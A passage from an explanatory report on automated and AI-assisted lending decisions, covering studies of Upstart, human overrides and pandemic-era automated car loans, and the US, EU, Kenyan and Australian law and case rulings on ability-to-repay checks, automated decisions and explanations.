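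The researchers compared Upstart's model with a traditional one that the company had developed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. The traditional model used more than 1,400 variables from credit reports, along with income and loan amount. Given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, it ranked the one who repaid as safer 60% of the time. Adding Upstart's other data raised this to 64%, and Upstart's more complex model reached 66%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the added data and one-third from a better formula.

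According to the abstract of the published version of *Invisible Primes*, Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. The main beneficiaries are people with short credit histories, but a short history is not the disputed applicant's problem. Education and salaried work also help applicants.

Among the loans that Upstart funded, borrowers with a credit score of 620 defaulted about as often as those with 660. Upstart approved people with low scores only when its other data about them looked good enough. This tends to even out default rates among funded borrowers, so the similar rates don't show that the credit score is useless in this range. Among applicants Upstart refused, those with lower credit scores defaulted more often on credit cards. Di Maggio and colleagues found similar results whether people applied through a comparison site, an online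 advertisement or Upstart's own website. Unusual applicants are therefore less likely to explain the results, but Upstart's own selection of borrowers still affects the results.

The loans to people with scores below 660 earned slightly higher returns than the others. But for loans still running, the calculation assumed that the borrower would repay the remaining balance in full, so it left out later defaults. The model's average estimated probability of default was 22%, and the average annual cost of a loan was also 22% of the amount borrowed. Approval meant that Upstart's model predicted a loan would be profitable at a high price. A lender with the 8% margin and 11.8% break-even default rate from the earlier example would lose money on a typical loan from this pool.

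### What staff add, and how lenders track overrides

Human discretion had better results in trade credit, where companies give business customers time to pay for goods. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with such companies, all of which used a credit-scoring model from the same outside provider. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider to incorporate their own judgement into the model's score. According to Sutherland's summary in *Technology is changing lending* (2021), departures from the model's recommended credit line preceded bigger orders and larger falls in late payment.

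These lenders had continuing relationships with their customers and reviewed each customer's credit every month. They may have known things the model did not, and they could raise or lower a credit line by small amounts. An underwriter who sees a stranger's application once has neither advantage.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with evidence from small-business loans in China. Loan officers added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when decisions drew on more soft information (facts that are hard to reduce to numbers), and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the same research, says the lender relied on people until 2020, on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and on loan officers advised by AI after that. That the lender brought people back suggests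 it saw some value in them, although any differences in results between the three periods would also reflect changes in the economy.

None of these studies compares defaults on loans that staff approved despite failing a policy check with defaults on similar loans that passed. The OCC's warning that loans below a cut-off often perform worse is an examiner's observation, with no default rate given. A lender therefore has to measure the results of its own overrides.

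The practice is old. In 1997 the OCC described it in examination guidance on credit scoring, which it has since withdrawn. Lenders call an approval below the cut-off a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override. Besides tracking reasons and results, they count overrides as a share of the decisions that staff could have overridden. Suppose 2,000 applicants fail a policy rule and reviewers approve 100 of them for $20,000 each:

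| Recorded reason for the override | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented evidence that the rule ignores | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | $41,600 profit |
| Reviewer's general impression | 40 | 10 | 25% | $72,000 loss |
| All overrides | 100 | 14 | 14% | $30,400 loss |

The override rate is only 5%, but the overrides lose money overall. The breakdown by reason shows that the lender should keep the documented exceptions and stop the others. It does not show whether the rule was right about the remaining 1,900 applicants, because they never received a loan.

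Counting overrides would also have missed much of the problem at the car lender. An underwriter who arranges a loan at 124% of the car's value needs no exception, so the log shows no override. A lender should also look for approvals that cluster just inside a limit, such as debt-to-income ratios of 44.9%, and check whether those loans default unusually often.

### When conditions change

The car-loan experiment took place in a fairly stable economy. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) used American new-car loans made from 2018 to 2022 to examine what happened to automated approvals after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

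Lenders do not usually assign applications at random, so Khoei used credit score cutoffs that come close to doing so. At Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, the share of loans approved automatically jumps at certain scores, such as 720 at Nissan. A borrower with a score of 721 is much like one with 719 but is more likely to have been approved automatically. Khoei compared loans on either side of these scores, before and after the pandemic began.

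Before the pandemic, automated and human approvals performed about equally. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year and 14.3 points more likely within three. The size of the three-year estimate is doubtful, since only 2.7% of all these loans defaulted within three years, but its direction is more reliable. The estimate comes from dividing a small difference in default rates by a small difference in automation rates. Crossing one of the cutoff scores in this period raised the chance of automatic approval by about 5.5 points, so a gap in default rates of only 0.8 points becomes an estimated effect of more than 14 points.

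In a broader comparison with more believable numbers, the three-year default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at lenders that automated nearly everything than at lenders that also used human underwriters. The average default rate across all the loans was 4.7%. The lenders may have differed in other ways that mattered during the pandemic, although Khoei found no sign that their mix of borrowers had changed. The increase was concentrated among people with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. In the earlier experiment, software had its biggest advantage with low-score applicants, so a lender's good results with weak applicants in a stable economy may be a poor guide to its results in a crisis.

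Human underwriters appear to have responded by making smaller and shorter loans. Khoei suggests that they expected layoffs in the worst-affected industries and discounted credit scores inflated by government relief, but the data don't include the underwriters' reasons. The gap narrowed for loans made later, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their systems as new repayment records arrived. In the meantime, lenders with human underwriters increased the share of loans sent to them by only 2.6 percentage points, probably because trained staff were scarce.

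Di Maggio and colleagues found that payment problems rose less on Upstart's existing loans in early 2020 than on other online lenders' loans. The model had approved those borrowers before the pandemic, whereas Khoei studied approvals made after it began.

Upstart's model later had the opposite problem. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the model responded to signs of rising economic risk in the third quarter of 2025 by approving fewer people and charging higher rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. At 23.9%, the same applications would have produced nearly 70,000 more loans than the 428,000 Upstart reported. Pape reported in *Upstart stock drops as AI model ‘overreacts’ to macro signals* that the platform made $2.9 billion in loans, while analysts had expected $3.3 billion.

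Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, told investors that the model was "maybe overreacting", but that this was better than reacting too little. In its results announcement, Upstart (2025) had described the platform as "performing exactly as designed". Both statements could be true, because a model can follow its design and still be too sensitive. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, blamed real volatility in the economy, the model's design and chance variation in its data. Upstart did not reverse the tightening during the quarter, but it changed its calibration method and expected the change to halve unwanted monthly swings in the share of applications that become loans.

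Outsiders cannot confirm that the model was too cautious, because nobody knows how the loans that were not made would have performed. Lenders can notice excessive caution within weeks because they lose business, but excessive optimism may look like healthy growth until borrowers start to miss payments. A lender that watches only its approval numbers will therefore tend to correct excessive caution but miss excessive optimism. Upstart changed how it calculates the share of applications that become loans, starting with the fourth quarter of 2025, and restated earlier figures, so the 20.6% is not directly comparable with figures in later reports.

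### Applications rewritten by AI

Conditions also change when applicants learn to present themselves better. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) examines 231,144 loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on the American platform Prosper. At that time, individual lenders read each borrower's description and decided whether to bid. They funded 19,484 of the requests, and 35.3% of those loans defaulted.

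The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions, with instructions to make the case compelling and the borrower "sound trustworthy". In a sample of 120 requests, the rewrites raised human raters' willingness to lend by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers then built models to stand in for the lenders. They trained one to predict repayment and pick profitable loans, and another to copy the decisions lenders had made at the time.

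| Situation | Wrong approvals, model that predicts repayment | Return, same model | Wrong approvals, model that copies past lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 6.8% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Rewritten, model unchanged | 15.1% | 14.5% | 19.8% |
| Rewritten, model retrained on rewritten text | 12.2% | 20.6% | 24.4% |

A wrong approval here is a loan that the model accepts but that later defaults. Cong and colleagues calculate the rate by dividing by "positive cases", where most researchers would divide by the number of bad loans, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

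After ChatGPT rewrote the borrowers' descriptions, the unchanged model did hardly better than one that did not use the text, which earned a return of 14.4%. This was probably because the rewriting made the descriptions more alike and removed differences that had helped to separate good borrowers from bad ones. After retraining, the model relied more on numbers such as debts and credit grade, and its returns partly recovered. The model that copied past lenders' decisions got worse with retraining, because it learned to associate the new style with those same decisions.

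The retrained model ranked borrowers as well as the original (both scored 0.75), but it wrongly approved more of them and wrongly refused fewer. This suggests that it had become more lenient. If so, a stricter cut-off might remove some of the extra bad loans.

These results come from a simulation. No applicant in the data used ChatGPT, and Prosper no longer relies on such descriptions. The researchers could observe repayment only on funded loans, though they made a statistical correction for this. The study is still a warning for any lender whose model reads the applicant's explanation, because a polished account could raise the disputed applicant's confidence score without changing the chance of repayment. It would not affect a policy check based on credit-bureau records.

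### What the records show about policy rules

Upstart's success in lending to people with low credit scores came from a model that chose among applicants who had passed policy rules. During the period Di Maggio and colleagues studied, Upstart required a minimum credit score of 600. It also automatically refused people with a debt-to-income ratio above 50%, or 45% in five states, and people who had filed for bankruptcy in the previous three years. The disputed applicant, with a score of 540 and a ratio of 58%, would have failed two of these rules whatever the model's output. The profitable loans in the data are evidence for letting a model choose among applicants who pass the rules, but they cannot show what would have happened if a high confidence score had overridden a rule.

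The researchers used the same limits to estimate how a refusal affects borrowers. Just below a ratio of 50%, about 20% of applicants received a loan, and just above it none did. If the model would have treated both groups alike, the rule prevented about one in five applicants just above the limit from getting a loan. Applicants who received a loan were about 20% less likely to default on a credit card in the following year. The size of this effect is doubtful, because a separate comparison of matched low-score applicants found a reduction of only 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 17%. Both methods still suggest that some borrowers do better with the loan.

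This comparison followed the borrowers' credit cards and mortgages rather than loans near the limit, so it doesn't show whether such a rule also costs the lender money. A lender can examine its own loans with ratios between 48% and 50%. If they default at well below the break-even rate, the lender has a reason to try a slightly higher limit, though these loans are much weaker evidence about an applicant at 58%.

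Some refused applicants had credit scores from 500 to 600, below the minimum, but were not behind on any account when they applied. Among them, education, type of job and device helped predict who would fall behind on other debts within about a year. A model might therefore be able to tell safer applicants from riskier ones in this range, but the data do not show how many of the safer ones would have repaid a new loan.

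A fixed rule can become looser without anyone editing it. Khoei notes that payment holidays and government support temporarily raised credit scores during the pandemic. Someone whose score rose from 580 to 610 for that reason would have passed a minimum of 600 with no lasting improvement in their finances. The policy check would have applied the rule correctly to an accurately recorded score. To detect that a score of 610 no longer indicated the same credit risk, the lender would have had to compare recent defaults among borrowers just above the minimum with those of earlier years.

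## What the law requires, and what courts and regulators have found

Lenders chose the policy rules described so far and could drop them, but they must also follow rules set by law. In the European Union, a lender may grant a loan like the disputed one only if an assessment of the applicant's finances indicates that they are likely to repay. American federal law has a similar rule for mortgages and a weaker one for credit cards, but no general one for unsecured instalment loans. None of these laws gives legal weight to a model's confidence score.

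### Must the lender check that the borrower can repay?

The answer depends on where the lender operates and what kind of credit it offers:

| Type of credit | Must the lender assess ability to repay? | Must it verify income? | If the assessment is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage | yes | yes, from third-party records | it must not lend |
| US credit card | yes, for the minimum payments | no | no explicit ban if the applicant has some income or assets |
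| US unsecured instalment loan | no general federal rule | no general federal rule | no general federal ban |
| EU consumer loan | yes | yes, with independent documents where necessary | it must not lend |

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress barred American lenders from making most home loans without a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay. Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements this requirement, lists eight factors the lender must consider, including income, employment, existing debts, credit history, and either the debt-to-income ratio or the income left after debt payments.

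Suppose the disputed applicant offered a home as security for the $20,000. Regulation Z sets no maximum debt-to-income ratio, so 58% would not rule out the loan. But its official commentary lists facts that may show a lender was unreasonable in determining that a borrower could repay, including that the lender applied underwriting standards inconsistently without reasonable justification or disregarded evidence that the borrower would have too little left for other expenses. A lender that waived its 45% limit because of a 0.97 score would have to defend that score as a reasonable justification, which would be hard if it did not know what the score measured.

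A lender is presumed to have complied if the loan is a "qualified mortgage", a category that restricts fees and risky terms. The main version of this category once required a debt-to-income ratio of 43% or less. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) replaced that limit with a fixed one based on the loan's price.

A credit card issuer must consider whether the applicant can make the minimum payments, given their income or assets and their existing obligations. It can rely on the applicant's stated income or on a statistical estimate. If the disputed applicant used the full $20,000 limit, and the minimum payment were an illustrative 3% of the balance, they would owe $600 a month and have $660 left for everything else. Regulation Z requires the issuer to have a reasonable written policy for weighing such figures, but does not set a minimum amount the applicant must have left.

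The disputed loan is an unsecured instalment loan, so neither rule applies to it. In 2017 the CFPB issued an ability-to-repay rule for payday and similar loans, but it revoked those requirements in 2020, before lenders had to comply. Some states have their own requirements. Under federal safety standards, insured banks should also consider a borrower's overall financial condition before committing to lend. Those standards exist to keep banks sound, and supervisors, not borrowers, enforce them.

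The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies from 20 November 2026 through the member states' national laws and generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000. According to a summary by the European Parliament, lenders must base their creditworthiness assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other circumstances, in proportion to the size, length and risk of the loan. They may not use social networks as an external source of information.

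The disputed lender's two policy rules, on credit score and debt-to-income ratio, do not account for living expenses. If the applicant's rent, food and other necessities cost $1,100 a month, the $1,260 left after existing debt payments would cover them, but the $927 left after the new loan's payment would not. A lender in the EU would need to consider these expenses too, even for applicants who pass both rules.

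The directive allows the loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations as agreed, but it does not define "likely" as a percentage. A borrower with a 25% probability of default is likely to repay in the everyday sense, although the lender in the earlier example would lose money on average. A lender that charges enough could also make money on borrowers who will probably default. A loan can therefore pass either the legal test or the break-even test and fail the other, so it should have to pass both.

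An EU lender may also find a mistaken approval harder to undo than an ordinary contract. Under the directive's text, as reproduced by Lawplayer, a lender may not later cancel the agreement, or change it to the consumer's detriment, because it assessed creditworthiness incorrectly, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. The lender would therefore have to honour a loan approved because the software misread a genuine payslip as $4,050. It could cancel or change the loan if the applicant had forged the payslip, but it would have to demonstrate the forgery. EU lenders therefore have a legal as well as a financial reason to check the income before signing.

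Kenya may adopt a similar duty. TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to verify income before issuing mobile loans* (2026) reports that a draft framework from March would require providers to make "a reasonable assessment" that the customer can repay without financial hardship before issuing any loan. Kenyan digital lenders often approve loans in seconds using mobile-money transactions, airtime use and phone data, with little verification of income or expenses. According to central bank figures, the default rate is more than 80% for loans below 1,000 shillings (about $8) and about 69% for loans from 1,000 to 5,000 shillings. The figures don't show whether income checks would have prevented those defaults, and a thorough check could cost more than a small loan earns.

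### Must a person be available?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

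In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union settled whether a score can be such a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender a negative assessment of a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A German court found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied.

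The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to establish, carry out or end a contract. If only the bank's step counted as the decision, the applicant would have no one to ask for an explanation, because the bureau could say that the bank decided and the bank could say that it didn't know how the score worked. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

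The case concerned a refusal, but approving a loan also establishes a contract. If a vendor supplied the disputed applicant's score of 0.97 and the lender's staff accepted nearly every score that high, the vendor's score could itself be the decision under Article 22, even if a person clicked "approve" each time. Under the judgment, this depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score in practice, so a record of how often staff depart from it would be important evidence.

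A policy check that can block the loan makes the score less decisive, but the check can also fall under Article 22. The article covers automated processing with or without AI, so software that refuses the applicant because 58% is above the 45% limit makes an automated decision. The lender needs one of the three exceptions for that refusal and, under the contract or consent exception, a person who can reconsider it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make the contract exception easier to use, so lenders that rely on that exception have reason to follow the proposal.

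The Consumer Credit Directive's right to human intervention is broader than Article 22's in one respect, because it applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person takes the final decision. A consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

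All these rights depend on the applicant asking. Someone refused because of a misread payslip has a reason to ask, but someone approved because of one will probably accept the loan. The EU rights therefore do little to catch wrong approvals, and they don't require anyone to read the disputed application before the payout. Such a review might not help anyway, since loan specialists in experiments often approved bad loans.

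Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 is similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. It includes the right to human intervention and to contest an automated decision, according to *What Kenya and Nigeria now require of AI in credit decisions*, an article by the software vendor FinBox. American federal law has no comparable general right for loan applicants.

The Central Bank of Kenya has warned banks that they must seek approval before using AI to approve or reject loans, Ngugi reports in *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans*. This approval does not mean that a person reviews any individual loan. It could still prevent a badly designed system from repeating one mistake across thousands of loans, provided that whoever gives the approval can judge how the system will behave.

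TechCabal's *Kenya targets "high-risk" AI use with jail terms and fines* (2026) reports that a separate Kenyan draft bill would make it a crime to operate high-risk AI without approval from a new commission, with fines of up to five million shillings ($38,000) or up to three years in prison. The bill covers credit scoring, among other uses, and company directors could be personally liable.

Kenya published new regulations for non-bank lenders on 29 September 2026 that include safeguards for automated credit decisions. Pulse Kenya's *Parliament to CBK* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee told the central bank in November to suspend the regulations and redraft disputed clauses. The committee objected mainly to the regulator's broad powers and the size of the penalties, but a suspension would also delay the safeguards.

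### Must the lender give reasons?

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an American lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors that lowered the score.

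A policy check makes these notices easier to write, but its output is not always enough. Under Regulation B, it is insufficient to cite the lender's internal policies or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Credit score 540, minimum 600" would therefore be a poor reason. The lender should give the main factors behind the score, which may include the missed payments. The failed ratio rule is easier to state as a reason, and the regulation's sample notice lists excessive obligations in relation to income.

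Relying on a language model's explanation of its own decision is riskier. The official commentary to Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A notice that copied the model's explanation for rejecting the dental hygienist's ungrammatical application would have cited her credit score and omitted the grammar, which changed the decision. If the lender refuses a loan because of a rule in ordinary code, it at least knows which test the applicant failed.

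A wrong approval triggers no such notice, because approving the requested loan is not an adverse action. The lender doesn't have to explain the approval to the borrower or anyone else outside the company. American lenders must generally give a different notice when a credit report leads them to offer materially worse terms than they give many other customers. The applicant in the disputed case might get that notice, or a credit score disclosure in its place, but it would explain the price of the loan, not why the lender thought the applicant could afford it. A lender that records its reasons only for refusals will have little evidence when it investigates a wrong approval.

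EU law also lets approved borrowers ask for an explanation, because the directive ties that right to the assessment, not to a refusal. In 2025 the Court of Justice explained what a similar right under the GDPR requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must see the information and weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the protection of those secrets.

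The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. The policy check allows an exact explanation for the disputed application, because the applicant would have passed both rules with debt payments of $1,350 or less and a credit score of at least 600. The 0.97 confidence score has no similarly simple explanation, because changing one fact in the file could alter a language model's output unpredictably.

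### American guidance on models and agents

Besides rules about individual loans, bank supervisors publish guidance on how banks should manage their models. The main American text is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued jointly in April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

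The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A scorecard fitted to past loans qualifies. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use.

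In the disputed case, both the language model that proposes the loan and the policy check that stops it could therefore fall outside the guidance. The check's status is less certain if the lender set its limits by statistical analysis, for example by finding the debt-to-income ratio at which loans start to lose money, because the 45% limit would then be based on statistical theory. But the check would still only compare two numbers and return pass or fail, which hardly fits the description of a complex method that produces estimates.

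A bank is still responsible for managing these systems despite the gap. The same footnote says that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance does not cover. For models within its scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. But they can act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

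For a conventional scorecard, SR 26-2 offers advice that closely fits the disputed case. A bank that uses a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis of the new use and its limits, and review its existing controls. If a scorecard was tested only on borrowers with credit scores of 600 or more, an applicant at 540 would fall outside the tested range. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and having independent experts with enough standing in the bank to force changes. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

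The agencies planned to ask banks about the excluded systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, would come "in the near future". In June, a Reuters report published by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned, and there was no public sign of it by early December. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request about how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

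According to Reuters' sources, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have meanwhile asked individual banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and to say whether they have a "kill switch". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October regulators were also asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and whether banks can audit their decisions. A lender with an enforced policy check and a complete log could answer most of these questions for its loan system.

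In November the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. American federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and it covers credit decisions. It creates no new requirements for banks.

Its main principle is that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure, however simple or advanced the software is. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The same could apply to a policy check that releases payments. The check is too simple to be a model under SR 26-2, but one wrong limit in its rules could affect every loan.

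According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's illustrative four-tier scale puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, "high". A system like the one described for Liv, which approves and pays out a loan in seconds, would therefore rank above one like Ada, which leaves the decision to an underwriter. The score also depends on whether the bank can reverse a decision and trace it to reasons good enough for a refusal notice.

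The framework distinguishes two forms of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. When each loan takes three seconds, only a person in the loop could stop a particular payout, unless the bank built in a delay. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A reviewer who sees only "approve, 0.97" would have little information for deciding whether to intervene.

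### The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except for AI that detects financial fraud. This category does not cover loans to companies, so it would not apply to the corporate applications at Erste Bank.

The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, examine its training data for possible bias, document how it works and build it to record events automatically. The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people should be able to disregard its output or stop it, and should be aware that they may rely on it too much. A lender that uses the system has to assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI in decisions about them. Before first using the system, the lender must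 also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt until their developers significantly change the design. The postponement does not affect the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, so lenders already have to assess borrowers and respond to requests for human intervention.

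As with SR 26-2, a simple policy check probably falls outside the AI Act. According to the Act's introductory text, its definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that copies figures from payslips may also be exempt from the high-risk duties as a narrow procedural task, as long as it does not profile people. A lender that tested only the systems the Act calls high-risk could therefore miss the program that misread the payslip in the earlier example.

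### Westpac's automated home loans

An Australian court has ruled on whether automated loan approval met a bank's legal duty to assess borrowers. In 2017, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sued Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, over roughly 262,000 home loans that the bank's software had approved from 2011 to 2015. Australian law required Westpac to assess whether each loan was unsuitable for the customer, including whether the customer could repay it without substantial hardship.

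Westpac asked applicants for their living expenses, but its main affordability calculation used a benchmark based on surveys of household spending. ASIC argued that the bank had therefore not made the required assessment. The software used the declared expenses for only one check, referring the application to a person if they were more than 70% of the applicant's verified income.

ASIC and Westpac agreed on a penalty of A$35 million in 2018, but the judge refused to approve it because they did not agree on how Westpac had broken the law. After a trial, the Federal Court dismissed ASIC's case in 2019. The court held that the law required lenders to make an assessment but let them choose the method. The judge reasoned that declared expenses do not necessarily show what borrowers can afford, because people can cut some of their spending to pay for a home. The appeal court upheld the decision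 two to one in 2020.

ASIC's allegation therefore failed, and the case does not support the idea that automated approval is unlawful in itself. It also doesn't show that the benchmark predicted hardship well, because that question was not before the court. A lender in the EU should be cautious about relying on the case, since the Consumer Credit Directive specifically requires information on the consumer's expenses. An average household's spending may be a poor guide to the expenses of an applicant who pays unusually high rent.

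### Loans allegedly predicted to fail

In January 2023, the CFPB and New York's attorney general sued Credit Acceptance, an American company that finances used cars through dealers, in federal court, alleging that it approved borrowers despite its own model's predictions. They said the company predicted how much it would collect on each loan and paid the dealer accordingly, so it could profit even when it expected the borrower to default. They also alleged that it did not consider whether borrowers could afford the loans. Credit Acceptance denied wrongdoing. The CFPB withdrew in April 2025, leaving New York to continue the case.

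Massachusetts had brought a similar case, which Credit Acceptance settled in 2021 for $27.2 million. The state's attorney general alleged that the company had made loans that it knew or should have known many borrowers could not repay. The settlement is not a court finding that the allegations were true.

The break-even formula shows how such a business could work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lender earns 40% of the money it advances if a loan goes well and loses only 20% on a default, because it charges a high price, advances little and can resell the car. The break-even probability of default is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. Even if 60% of its borrowers defaulted, the lender would expect a profit of four cents per dollar lent.

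Better calibration would not protect those borrowers. With a perfectly calibrated model, the lender could identify which loans were profitable, including many that the borrower would probably fail to repay. The policy check would not help either if the lender wrote the rules only to protect its own profit. An ability-to-repay law addresses this problem by requiring the lender to assess the borrower's finances, regardless of how much the lender stands to earn.

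### Earnest's model and its automatic refusals

A policy rule can itself create legal risk. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the Massachusetts attorney general. One allegation concerned a rule that automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card (US permanent residency). The attorney general said this created a risk of discrimination based on national origin. Ordinary software can apply such a rule perfectly, but a guarantee that every decision followed the written rules would have been no defence.

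Another allegation was that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by giving weight to the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such disparities, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions and had given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. No court ruled on these allegations.

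The settlement requires Earnest to set up written policies, fair-lending tests and internal controls for its models. The tests matter most for a lender that relies on a policy check, because the check cannot detect disparities between groups. If a rule excludes one group more often than others, the lender has to ask whether the rule predicts repayment and whether a less harmful rule would predict it equally well.
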